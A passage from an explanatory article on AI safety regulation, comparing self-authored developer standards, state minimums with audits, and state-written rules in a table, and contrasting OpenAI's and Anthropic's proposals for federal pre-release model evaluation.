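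If the state wrote the limit itself, the developer would have to stop at 60 percent. It might argue that the state had chosen a bad test, or that the score shouldn't count because experts had helped the model answer. Those are reasonable arguments, and a regulator with scientific staff could answer them better than a court.

The table sets out how the designs would probably differ, assuming that the state writes its minimum mainly as a rule about conduct.

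| | Self-authored standard alone | Self-authored standard with a state minimum and audits | Rules written by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vagueness** | Companies can clarify their own promises, but not the state's terms | Fewer empty promises, but more state terms to dispute | Depends almost entirely on how well the state defines its terms |
| **Compelled speech** | Companies must publish their approach to contested risks | The same, plus any audit findings they must publish | Little, unless the rules also require reports |
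| **Revision** | Companies can weaken promises at will | Companies can revise, but not below the minimum | Only the legislature or an agency can change the rules |
| **Finding breaches** | Depends on company documents, employees and critics | Auditors can check records every year | Depends on inspectors, audits and whether anyone can measure compliance |

The companies disagree about how much power a government examiner should have. OpenAI's June proposal would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system based on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

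Either system needs tests that experts accept and definitions that lawyers can apply, and both may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology drew a comparison with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled how to define the incidents that companies must report. The institute's main worry about OpenAI's plan was that Congress might override the state laws quickly but build the federal system slowly, leaving a period when neither worked.
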